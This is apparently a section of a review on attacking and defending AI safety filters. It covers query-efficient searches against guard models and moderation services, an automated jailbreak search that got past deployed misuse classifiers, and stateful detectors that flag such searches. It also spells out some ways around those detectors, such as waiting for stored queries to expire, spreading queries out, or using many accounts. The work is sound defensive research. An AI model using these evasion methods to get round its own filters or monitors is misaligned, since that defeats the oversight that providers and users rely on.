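Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. They calculate that one of the attacks designed to avoid flags makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If accounts are banned after ten flags, the flagged queries would use up ten accounts. If accounts are limited to 2,400 posts a day and the attacker opens a new one on reaching the limit, the unflagged queries would take about 400 accounts. Ten accounts could make the same million queries in about 42 days, so the attack requires some mixture of accounts and time.

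Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that can use any ratio between the weights of flagged and unflagged queries. When a flagged query counted as 1,000 unflagged ones, their version of HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 12.3 on one ImageNet network, compared with 23.7 for the original at the same weighted total. When a flagged query counted as only two, their version reached 2.13 and the original 2.24. The method therefore helps mainly when flagged queries carry a very high weight. It also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image, which isn't true of every classifier.

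Preparing a query also takes computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation attacks on language models needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient-based attack took about 400 trillion operations per request, and one based on ready-made templates took 23 trillion. The template attack also had a higher success rate after ten queries, at 94% against 73%.

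On a much smaller model, the template attack reached 99% and needed only 8 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests. This count includes the computation the model uses to answer, which is greater for a larger model whether or not the request is harmful. The difference in counts may therefore overstate how much harder the larger model is to attack. On a commercial service, the provider supplies the model's computation, so the computation the attacker supplies may differ much less.

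### Transfer to unseen inputs

The searches in the table fit a perturbation to one image and must start again for the next. If an alteration also works on other inputs, the search takes far fewer queries per success. Transfer to unseen inputs is the share of inputs not used in the search that the filter initially rejects but accepts after the same alteration.

Suppose a search uses 953 flagged queries to find an alteration that transfers to 30% of unseen inputs. Applying the alteration to 1,000 of them would produce 300 acceptances and 700 more flags. Including the search, that is 5.5 flags per acceptance, compared with 953 for a search that must be repeated for each input. A success rate measured on the inputs used in the search would probably be higher than 30%, because the search fitted the alteration to them. Researchers therefore need to set aside test inputs before the search begins.

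Transfer can also mean that an altered input works on a different classifier. An attacker could then search on a private copy of another model and send the target only the finished result. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks make no flagged queries during the search but have limited success. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, alterations developed on one language model succeeded on another for 15% of harmful requests. If a filter flagged the failures, the attacker would receive almost six flags for every success.

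### What a sound test reports

A success rate at a single query budget doesn't show how many queries the attack needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models that both write a defamatory article, one at the first request and the other at the tenth. With a budget of ten queries, the attack has a 100% success rate on both. Reporting the rate at several budgets would show the difference. If a filter punishes violations, an evaluation should report flagged queries as well as total queries, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

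The test's enforcement rules should also be stated, such as how many flags lead to a ban and whether the service limits queries. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers judge attacks too leniently because they let the attacker query a model without limit while the defender does nothing. They examined four documented attacks on real systems, and in each the attackers could either query the model freely or obtain a copy. A success rate measured with unlimited queries and a passive defender applies to systems that allow the same freedom.

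Researchers differ on how much a simulated attacker should know about the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) on 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers, who knew each defence and designed their attacks around it, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A test that uses only standard attacks can therefore make a weak defence look strong. Eykholt and colleagues accept that attackers will suspect a defence is there, but note that learning its details takes effort and extra queries, and that a wrong guess may alert the provider. Both concerns are reasonable, and evaluators can address them by reporting one result for an attacker who knows the defence from the start and another for one who has to discover it, counting the effort, queries and risk of detection involved.

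Every rate also needs a confidence interval, because a different sample of inputs would have given a different result. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) uses a standard formula for the number of attacks to test:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected success rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.5 and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 384. That margin is too wide to be useful when successes are rare. By Wan and colleagues' labels, 22 of 520 replies were successes for one model and 26 of 520 for the other. Wilson's method, which suits small proportions, gives 95% intervals of 2.8% to 6.3% and 3.4% to 7.2%, so we can't tell from these data which model is safer.

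Query counts need confidence intervals too. Eykholt and colleagues ran an attack that uses a classifier's scores 100 times on each of two networks. It took an average of 63 queries on an ordinary network and 72 on one trained to resist attacks. The 95% margins of error were 11 and 14 queries, so the apparent benefit of the training could easily be chance.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) deals specifically with rare events, for which small tests are least informative. If an attack fails on all 100 inputs in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Sending each input 50 times wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much, because repeated results for one input reveal little about the others. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the judge mistakes refusals for successes, a larger test will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

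## How stable are text and image safety filters when tested?

A filter may accept prohibited content because it misjudges the content, because an irrelevant detail such as the wording changes the verdict, or because someone searched for a version it accepts. Researchers measure ordinary error by sending a fixed set of inputs and comparing the verdicts with correct labels. They measure instability by sending two versions of an input that deserve the same verdict and counting how often the verdicts differ. They measure resistance to search by letting an attacker use each answer to choose the next input. Papers often call all these failures successful attacks, but only a test that includes a search shows what a persistent attacker could achieve.

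### Errors on fixed sets of text

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The 1,445 prompts included harmless questions, openly harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, at 85.3%, but only 33.8% on the 145 prompts written specially for the test.

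Young did not adjust any prompt in response to a guard's answers, so this is a test of ordinary error on difficult inputs. The 85.3% also includes the new prompts. On the 1,300 prompts from published collections, Qwen3Guard scored 91.0%, so the like-for-like drop is 57 percentage points. The table shows five of the ten guards:

| Guard | Harmless prompts accepted | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
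|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

By the paper's totals, 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that accepted everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points that has nothing to do with novelty. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to accepting everything. If it had caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts in both sets, its accuracy would still have dropped from about 51% to 27%, which is nearly the whole drop in the table. Its main problem is that it accepts too much, which fits the earlier finding of *SEA-SafeguardBench* that this model did best with a threshold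 around 0.1 instead of 0.5.

The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 36% of the harmful ones, compared with about 90% of the harmful public prompts. The margin of error for 145 prompts, about eight points, is also far too small to explain the drop. Young suggests that the model may have learned the style of public test prompts, or seen the prompts themselves in training. The new prompts may also be harder, since their author wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and an honest user could have sent some of them.

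Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points of accuracy, and Young considers it the best at generalising, but it started from a lower accuracy. Young reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, yet it classified only 49.9% of them correctly, so more than a third of its replies to harmful prompts were apparently not usable verdicts. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6%. An operator who blocks a request whenever the guard fails to give a verdict would miss far fewer harmful prompts than one who lets the request through.

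Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of newer systems, including commercial ones. The team sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the public collection JailbreakBench to five general-purpose language models used as judges, and to Jev, a judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Without any attack, the six systems caught 79% to 89% of the harmful requests and flagged 9% to 27% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests were written to resemble the harmful ones, so the systems would probably flag a much smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

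### Text verdicts that change without good reason

Some filters give different answers to the same input. When Li, Huang and colleagues sent each input twice more, unchanged, the language model judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts, and Jev changed at most 1%. Some of these changes may have been only between blocking a request and sending it to a human reviewer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that two runs of a guard that writes out its reasoning first reached different verdicts on the same text in 2.5% of cases. Researchers need such a baseline because an alteration that changes 5% of a judge's verdicts has had no measurable effect if repeating the original input changes just as many.

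The operator's instructions can also affect a guard's accuracy. A guard built from a language model receives the content inside a template that specifies what to judge and how to answer. Young tested seven templates on five of the guards, using the same 1,445 prompts each time. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

Harmless text around a request can also change the verdict. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, took 6,795 harmful queries and added five Wikipedia passages to each. They asked five guards to judge every query with and without the passages, and calculated

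flip rate = inputs whose verdict changes ÷ all inputs

The flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24% across guards. The guards ran at temperature 0, which removes most random variation, so noise probably caused few of the flips.

The flip rate can be measured without correct labels, but it counts both corrections and new mistakes. Because all these queries were harmful, She and colleagues could tell the two apart. On average, 72% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful queries that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

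The passages also changed about 14% of verdicts on 1,569 harmless queries from collections that test whether filters reject too much, but here only a third of the flips were for the worse. In both tests, the passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false positives and increased misses, much as a higher threshold would. A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and randomly chosen passages caused flips too.

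When the guards judged a chatbot's answers instead of users' queries, their flip rates ranged from 5% to 15% and averaged 8.4%. She and colleagues examined 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A guard's stability in one role did not predict its stability in the other. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate of all five guards on queries, but the lowest of the three Llama Guard versions on answers.

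Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, changed the wording of the content itself. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers, and kept the versions that the same model judged equivalent in meaning. Six guards then gave each version a safety score from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, as a range across the six guards:

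| Guard's score for the original answer | Originals with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24% to 83% |
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | under 1% |

The top row suggests that a guard's confidence in an "unsafe" verdict means little, but the figures need careful interpretation. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of the originals would have at least one changed verdict. Some of the groups also seem to have been very small, since one guard's 83.33% matches 5 out of 6 and another's 35.71% matches 5 out of 14.

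Some flips probably also corrected mistakes. In the paper's example, a guard scored one polite refusal 0.98 and another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 0.41. Both are harmless, so the second verdict was a false positive. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often rewording would get harmful text accepted. They do show that all six guards responded to wording as well as meaning, although training on paraphrases reduced the effect.

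Commercial text filters have shown similar instability. *MTTM* (2023) tested services from Google, Baidu and Huawei with altered versions of toxic messages that should have received the same verdict as the originals. For each service, the highest share of test messages that exposed an error was between 51% and 84%. The services may have changed since then.

### Three commercial image services

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They altered images in seven simple ways, including blurring, random noise and colour changes. They did not use the services' answers to design the changes, so the audit measured how unstable the filters were.

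The test included an image only if the service had flagged the unaltered version, so the attack success rate excludes images the service would have missed anyway. Some of the flagged images may have been harmless, in which case a successful attack only corrected a false positive. This matters little in the main comparison, which used 1,000 images from a collection of pornography. The services flagged 912, 962 and 985 of them.

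The definition of "flagged" matters more. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no decision, but the other two return labels or likelihoods, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off. They counted an image as flagged if Amazon's service gave it any moderation label, or if Google's rated any category at least "likely". Other cut-offs would have produced different rates, so the figures do not reliably rank the three services.

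Three of the seven changes have no adjustable strength. Eight of their nine success rates across the three services were between 0.8% and 8.1%, and the ninth was 44%. Every service had at least one change that altered fewer than 2% of its verdicts, so random variation in the answers can't explain the higher rates.

The other four changes vary in strength, and a strong enough one destroys the picture. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum similarity to the original. They used MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 if they are identical. For each image, they took the strongest version tested that still met the minimum. For example, if four strengths of blurring give similarities of 0.95, 0.82, 0.66 and 0.51, they would use the third strength with a minimum of 0.6 and the second with a minimum of 0.8.

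With a minimum MS-SSIM similarity of 0.6, one adjustable change altered 30% to 46% of the verdicts, depending on the service. Success rates were lower with higher minimums. But MS-SSIM only approximates human judgement, and a similarity of 0.6 doesn't guarantee that viewers would still recognise the content. The three fixed changes had no minimum similarity.

Alecci and colleagues also measured the smallest change that altered a decision by OpenAI's service. For each flagged image and each adjustable change, they recorded

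ε* = the lowest tested strength at which the service accepts the image

This is the distance to the decision boundary along one path, similar to what Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack measures in a single direction. OPT then searches for a direction in which the boundary is closer. The audit did not include such a search, which might find much smaller changes that cross the boundary.

To compare different kinds of change, the researchers divided each ε* by the greatest strength they tested. For two of the four changes, the median was about 0.4, which they describe as relatively low, but this figure depends on the range they chose. Doubling the maximum strength would have lowered the median for the same images to about 0.2, even though the service would have been just as stable. The verdict changed at some strength for between 86% and 100% of the images, but the experiment did not require altered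 images to stay similar to the originals, so the most heavily altered ones may have been unrecognisable.

Stability also varied with the content, though Alecci and colleagues tested this only on OpenAI's service. The three fixed changes altered 1.3% to 8.1% of verdicts on the pornographic images, 14% to 21% on a collection of memes, and 16% to 35% on images of sexual content, violence and self-harm from UnsafeBench, a general test set. Within UnsafeBench, verdicts were least stable on self-harm and generally most stable on violence.

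The images' initial distance from the decision boundary may explain much of this. The service had flagged 91% of the pornographic images, but only 23% of the UnsafeBench images and 12% of the memes. These shares are not detection rates, because the UnsafeBench and meme collections also contain harmless images. Pornography is a clear case for a filter, whereas many of the flagged images in the mixed collections may have scored just above the threshold. The service returns scores, so researchers could test this explanation by comparing images that started with similar scores.

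The audit counted only changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so it can't show whether an alteration pushes verdicts towards "safe", as the Wikipedia passages did for the text guards, or makes them less reliable in both directions. The difference matters to an operator because a lower threshold could offset a consistent push but not random errors.

### Searching for a version that the filter accepts

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that LAION, a research organisation, had used to remove sexual images from a collection of several billion web images. It is a small classifier on top of CLIP, a public model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The detector caught 99.6% of the unsafe test images.

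The researchers then calculated a perturbation for each image that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. The detector caught only 28.2% of the perturbed images. This grey-box attack used the gradients of the public CLIP model, but no knowledge of the classifier that LAION had added. With full access to both parts, the researchers reduced the detection rate to zero. The grey-box attack also made the detector reject harmless images, cutting the share it accepted from 98.2% to 13.1%.

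A filter that makes almost no errors on ordinary inputs can therefore be very weak against deliberate attack. The result shows that accepted images exist very close to most unsafe ones, but not how many queries a black-box search would need to find them. The attack used gradients to calculate what a black-box search has to estimate from the filter's answers. An operator who builds a filter on a public model gives outsiders part of the advantage of having gradients.

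*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured both ordinary error and the effect of deliberate search on the same 5,002 Chinese texts, which had slipped past platforms' filters and were later reported by users. Seven large language models acting as moderators missed 38.4% of the texts in their original form. Another language model then rewrote the texts over twelve rounds, guided by the moderators' answers. After that, the moderators accepted 80.3% in a form that an automated judge still rated as recognisably harmful. The miss rate before rewriting was nearly half this final rate.

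The increase depends heavily on the rewriting model. Against one moderator, which had missed 37.1% of the unaltered texts, three rewriting models reached success rates of 73.0%, 39.9% and 12.3%. The second rate is barely above the unaltered baseline, and the third is below it, mainly because that model usually refused to produce harmful rewrites. Each verdict also came with a reason, which is more feedback than many platforms offer. Jian and colleagues did not measure false positives, so a moderator could do well on this test by rejecting almost everything.

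The search in *EvoHarmBench* keeps one rewriting strategy for each group of similar texts and replaces it only when a new one scores higher, so it is not population-based, despite the name.

### ToxSearch and moderation scores as fitness

Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, did use a population, with a moderation model as part of the search, but they were testing a chatbot. Their method evolves prompts. Each prompt goes to a language model, and Google's Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, rates the reply:

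fitness of a prompt = toxicity score of the reply

The search favours prompts whose replies score high, and a second language model varies and combines these prompts to make new ones. Early versions, which kept the population of prompts at a fixed size, quickly converged on one topic and failed to find toxic replies, so Shelar and Desell let the population grow to preserve variety.

A high fitness means that Perspective, the moderation model, recognised the reply as toxic, so *ToxSearch* doesn't show that anything got past a filter. If the chatbot gave a toxic reply that Perspective missed, the prompt would receive a low fitness and the search would probably discard it, leaving Perspective's false negatives out of the results. If Perspective mistakenly gave a harmless reply a high score, the search would keep the prompt, so the results mix the chatbot's weaknesses with Perspective's false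 positives.

Ten runs against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 437 distinct high-scoring prompts. The replies to these prompts scored between 0.28 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.34. When Shelar and Desell sent the same prompts to six other models, the mean scores were between 0.16 and 0.24, which they interpret as partial transfer. The loss from switching models may be smaller than this difference, because the search scored only one reply per prompt and kept the prompts that scored well. Since a chatbot's replies vary at random, retesting the prompts on the original model would probably have produced lower scores too.

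Two related tests also use a moderation model to score the chatbot's replies, and neither targets the moderation model itself. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes an earlier evolutionary search that also relied on Perspective. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) extends *ToxSearch* by grouping similar prompts into "species" and considering these groups when choosing parents, which helps keep the population diverse. It multiplies a prompt's fitness by 0.85 if the chatbot refuses, so that prompts that draw high-scoring refusals are less likely to survive.

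### What ordinary classifiers can tell us about filters

Few public tests use a population-based search against a safety filter. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an automated search had got past deployed filters, though it triggered many flags. But most of what is known about such searches comes from tests on networks that classify photographs, film reviews or news items.

Some of that knowledge should carry over, because many filters use the same kinds of network as these classifiers and apply a threshold to a continuous score, so a search has a similar boundary to work with. LAION's detector accepts images very close to ones it rejects, just as ImageNet networks mislabel images very close to ones they label correctly. The advantage of searching fewer numbers should apply whatever the labels mean, because it comes mostly from geometry.

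Success rates and query counts from attacks on ImageNet networks are much less likely to carry over to safety filters. An attack on an ImageNet network can usually succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while an attack on a filter has to get one particular answer and keep the content prohibited. A filter also probably has more inputs near its boundary, where a smaller change is enough to alter its answer.

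Unstable answers can also mislead a bisection, since a single wrong answer can send it in the wrong direction. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten answers would all be right only about 60% of the time, and errors are probably more common near the boundary, where bisection spends most of its queries. Instability also helps an attacker who needs only one acceptance and can resubmit a borderline input.

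*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far results carry over between models that make decisions from text or images, using 30 model configurations on text and 17 on images. The models' relative robustness depended on the task and the type of attack, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of robustness on another. Image perturbations optimised on some models often had little effect on others, even when the researchers used several models to create them.

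Lan and colleagues also checked whether the original label was still correct for each altered input. This check substantially lowered the measured success of attacks on both text and images, as Morris and colleagues' stricter rules had done for synonym swaps. Success rates measured on ordinary classifiers may therefore be too high even for those classifiers, aside from whether they apply to safety filters.

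## Can a provider notice the search while it runs?

Most filters classify each input separately, so they treat the hundredth variation on a prohibited picture like the first. But a search needs many variations, and a provider that compares them can notice the search before it succeeds.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated search that got past two deployed misuse classifiers by using only whether each query was allowed or blocked. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and about 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans. The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, adds that the search sets off many flags. The Institute expects that on ordinary accounts these flags would probably have led to bans. The queries cost only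 a few hundred dollars in each case, so the flags would have been a bigger obstacle than the price.

The Institute doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such a search. It advises providers to also monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It told both companies about the search before publishing. Both have since developed measures against it and are working with the Institute to test their defences. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards it uses alongside its classifiers.

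### Store, compare, set a threshold, act

Stateful detection judges a query together with earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a defence against searches on image classifiers. They assume that users need an account and that each new account costs something, such as a valid phone number or credit card. Their detector works in four steps:

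1. The provider stores every query from an account for a limited time, or up to a limited number. It keeps 256 numbers per image instead of the image itself. These come from a similarity encoder, a neural network trained to give a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy nearly the same numbers.
2. For each new query, the provider calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar queries in the account's record.
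3. It compares this average with a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.
4. If the average is below the threshold, the provider bans the account and clears its record. It can delay the ban so that the attacker can't tell which query gave the search away.

In a smaller version with three neighbours and a threshold of 1, someone uploading holiday photographs might have distances of 4, 5 and 6, which average 5. Someone searching around one picture might have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2, low enough to trigger a ban. A user who uploads the same photograph twice might have distances of 0, 5 and 7, which average 4, so one duplicate doesn't trigger a ban.

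Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two label-only attacks. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections before it succeeded. NES, which estimates a gradient from random samples, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections. Both attacks set off one detection for every 51 queries, which is the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

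Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the test let the attacker continue with a new account after each ban. The defence makes an attack use more accounts, and Chen and colleagues measure its effect by counting them. They also designed attacks to evade their own detector. The most successful of these still set off 97 detections on average and worked 76% of the time. Another set off 82 but worked only 14% of the time. An adaptive attacker could therefore use about two thirds fewer accounts than the Boundary Attack, but couldn't avoid detection.

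An attacker with one account could instead wait for the stored queries to expire whenever a detection was near. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, an attack with 97 detections would take 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. At the time, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute. Chen and colleagues calculated that storing 100 hours of queries at that rate would take 5.5 GB and cost the provider $0.14 a month.

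The detector can't flag a search that someone runs on a private copy of another model. It also does nothing about ordinary errors. The classifier in the test was 92% accurate, so someone who wanted any misclassified picture would need to send only about 13 unrelated ones.

### One record for all accounts

Bans matter less to an attacker with a large supply of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Such networks replace each banned account with a new one. Their customers wanted to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models, not to get past a filter, but the example shows how many accounts a determined group can obtain. If a detector got each account banned after 51 queries, a search of 660,000 queries would need about 13,000 accounts.

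*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all users. It first rounds the pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, into bands 50 units wide, so most very small changes disappear. It then applies a one-way hash to every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for some image collections), turning each run into a number from which nobody can practically recover the original values. A secret random value added before hashing prevents outsiders from calculating the same numbers. Blacklight keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint, and flags a new image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier image.

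A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs, and changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of them. A small perturbation therefore leaves most of the fingerprint unchanged, whereas two unrelated photographs share almost no hashes.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded, after an average of two to seven queries for all but the Boundary Attack, which took between 19 and 48. The false positive rate was below 0.1%.

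Blacklight rejects the queries it flags but doesn't ban the account. Li and colleagues argue that a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken rejection, and that an attacker with other accounts can continue after a ban. Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly all of a search's queries, because each one it misses gives the attacker an answer. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight caught 69% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96% of the queries from each of the other attacks. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

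Chen and colleagues' detector caught less than 2% of the queries in the same test, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against it. Much of this difference arises because the detector clears its record after each detection and needs 50 more queries before the next, so it can flag at most one query in 51. That rate is enough if the provider bans accounts after a detection, but not if it only rejects the flagged queries.

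Blacklight's detection rate also depends on how much an attacker is willing to change the image. When Li and colleagues tripled the permitted perturbation on CIFAR-10, the detection rate for HopSkipJump fell from 100% to 55%. Requiring fewer shared hashes for a flag raised it to 70%, but also raised the false positive rate to 0.74%. This matters for safety filters because someone posting a prohibited picture may accept visible changes.

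### Counting queries near the boundary

A provider can also check how close an account's queries are to the decision boundary. A search spends much of its time near the boundary, where ordinary inputs are less common. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier defence that counts a query as near the boundary if the classifier's two highest probabilities are almost equal, and flags accounts with many such queries. For a filter with one score, a query is near the boundary if its score is close to the threshold.

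Suppose a provider flags an account when at least 10 of its last 50 queries are near the decision boundary. It will almost certainly flag a search that sends half its queries there, and is extremely unlikely to flag an ordinary user who sends 2% there. But a historian of wartime atrocities might send 15% of their queries near the boundary of a violence filter. If those queries are independent, the historian has about a 21% chance of being flagged on any given 50. This method would probably cause more false alarms on a safety filter than on a classifier of animals and vehicles, because content policies have many disputed cases.

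Another objection, from Lee and colleagues, is that the warning may come too late, because an attacker whose queries are already near the boundary is close to success and can finish the search from another account.

### The trade-off with false positives

All these detectors have a threshold, and setting it to produce fewer false positives means missing more attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved that reducing false positives lowers the upper bound on the detection rate.

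In the simplest case, every image is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags a query that rounds to the same number as an earlier one. The attacker sends copies of an image with random noise added, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation β. The ceiling is then

detection rate ≤ 1 − P × (1 − false positive rate)

where P is the chance that the noise is larger than 0.5 in either direction, enough to move an image from the middle of one rounding interval into another. For β = 0.5, P is about 0.32. With a false positive rate of 10%, the detector can catch at most 71.4% of the noisy copies. With a rate of 1% the ceiling is 68.6%, and with 0.1% it is 68.3%. If the attacker doubles β to 1, the ceiling at a false positive rate of 1% falls to 38.9%.

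In this example, the spread of the attacker's queries matters far more than the false positive rate, and changing that rate below 1% hardly affects the ceiling. The proof therefore shows that a trade-off exists but gives little indication of its size at the rates a large service needs. To measure it, Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and another detector on up to a million images. Catching more attack queries always meant more false positives, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries spread out.

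### Similar queries from honest users

A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and a detector based on similarity alone can wrongly flag them as a search. When Lee and colleagues ran Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera stills, it flagged all 100 with its settings for small images and 96 with those for large images.

Their own detector, from June 2026, has two phases. The first looks for groups of similar queries. It accepts a looser match than Blacklight does, which makes spread-out searches harder to hide. It also adds secret randomness to the comparison. The second phase examines how the classifier's scores change over time, which the provider can see even if users receive only decisions.

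A search chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, so its scores tend to be related to those just before them. Lee and colleagues expect no such relation in ordinary camera footage. A simple measure of it is the lag-one autocorrelation:

r = sum of (sₜ − m)(sₜ₋₁ − m) ÷ sum of (sₜ − m)²

Here sₜ is the score of query t and m is the average score. For the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, r is 0.4. If the same scores come in the order 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, r is −0.2, which is the average r for five scores in random order. Five scores are far too few to tell a steady trend from random order reliably, and the detector only tests groups of at least 15 similar queries.

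Lee and colleagues report that their new detector had an average true positive rate of 1.00 and an average false positive rate of 0.06 across five attacks on ImageNet, compared with 0.91 and 0.42 for Blacklight. The new detector's false positive rate reached 0.09 for one attack on ImageNet and was zero for every attack on CIFAR-10.

But the 0.06 is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, rather than the usual share of harmless queries that were flagged. Suppose the detector flags all 50 attack queries in a stream that also contains 7,000 harmless ones. A rate of 0.06 would mean about three false flags by the paper's definition and 420 by the usual one. The paper also defines the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belonged to an attack, so the two rates should add up to 1, but they don't.

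In a separate test, the detector flagged none of 300 harmless sequences from each image collection. The sequences included camera stills and noisy copies of one picture. With no errors in 300 sequences, the true false-alarm rate for that mixture is probably below 1%.

### A few attacks among a million users

False positives are an even bigger problem when a detector looks for something as rare as a search. Suppose a service receives a million harmless sequences of queries and 100 attacks, and its detector catches every attack. If it also flags 6% of the harmless sequences, it raises 60,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 600 is real. Lower rates give these results:

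| Harmless sequences flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

The second row uses roughly the upper limit from Lee and colleagues' test of 300 sequences. A test of that size therefore can't show whether a detector is accurate enough for a service with millions of users. At 0.1%, the rate Chen and colleagues chose, a provider that banned every flagged account would still ban ten harmless users for each attacker.

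A provider can use the alarm to choose which sequences to check more thoroughly. If a second check dismissed 99% of the 60,000 false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, 600 false alarms and 90 attacks would remain. About 13% of the remaining alarms would be real, provided that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the alarm.

### Monitoring language models across accounts

Stateful detection is harder for text than for images. An attacker can reword a request freely, and many honest users ask nearly the same question, so the provider can't tell from wording or content alone whether queries belong to one search. It has to compare meanings and then judge whether a group of related queries is harmful.

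Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares conversations across accounts to catch cyberattacks that someone splits among many accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. An embedding model then turns the conversation into a vector, and the system adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier conversations or starts a new one. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

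Few requests need the last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Clustering also saves work, because the monitor can compare a request with 1,000 cluster centres instead of a million stored conversations.

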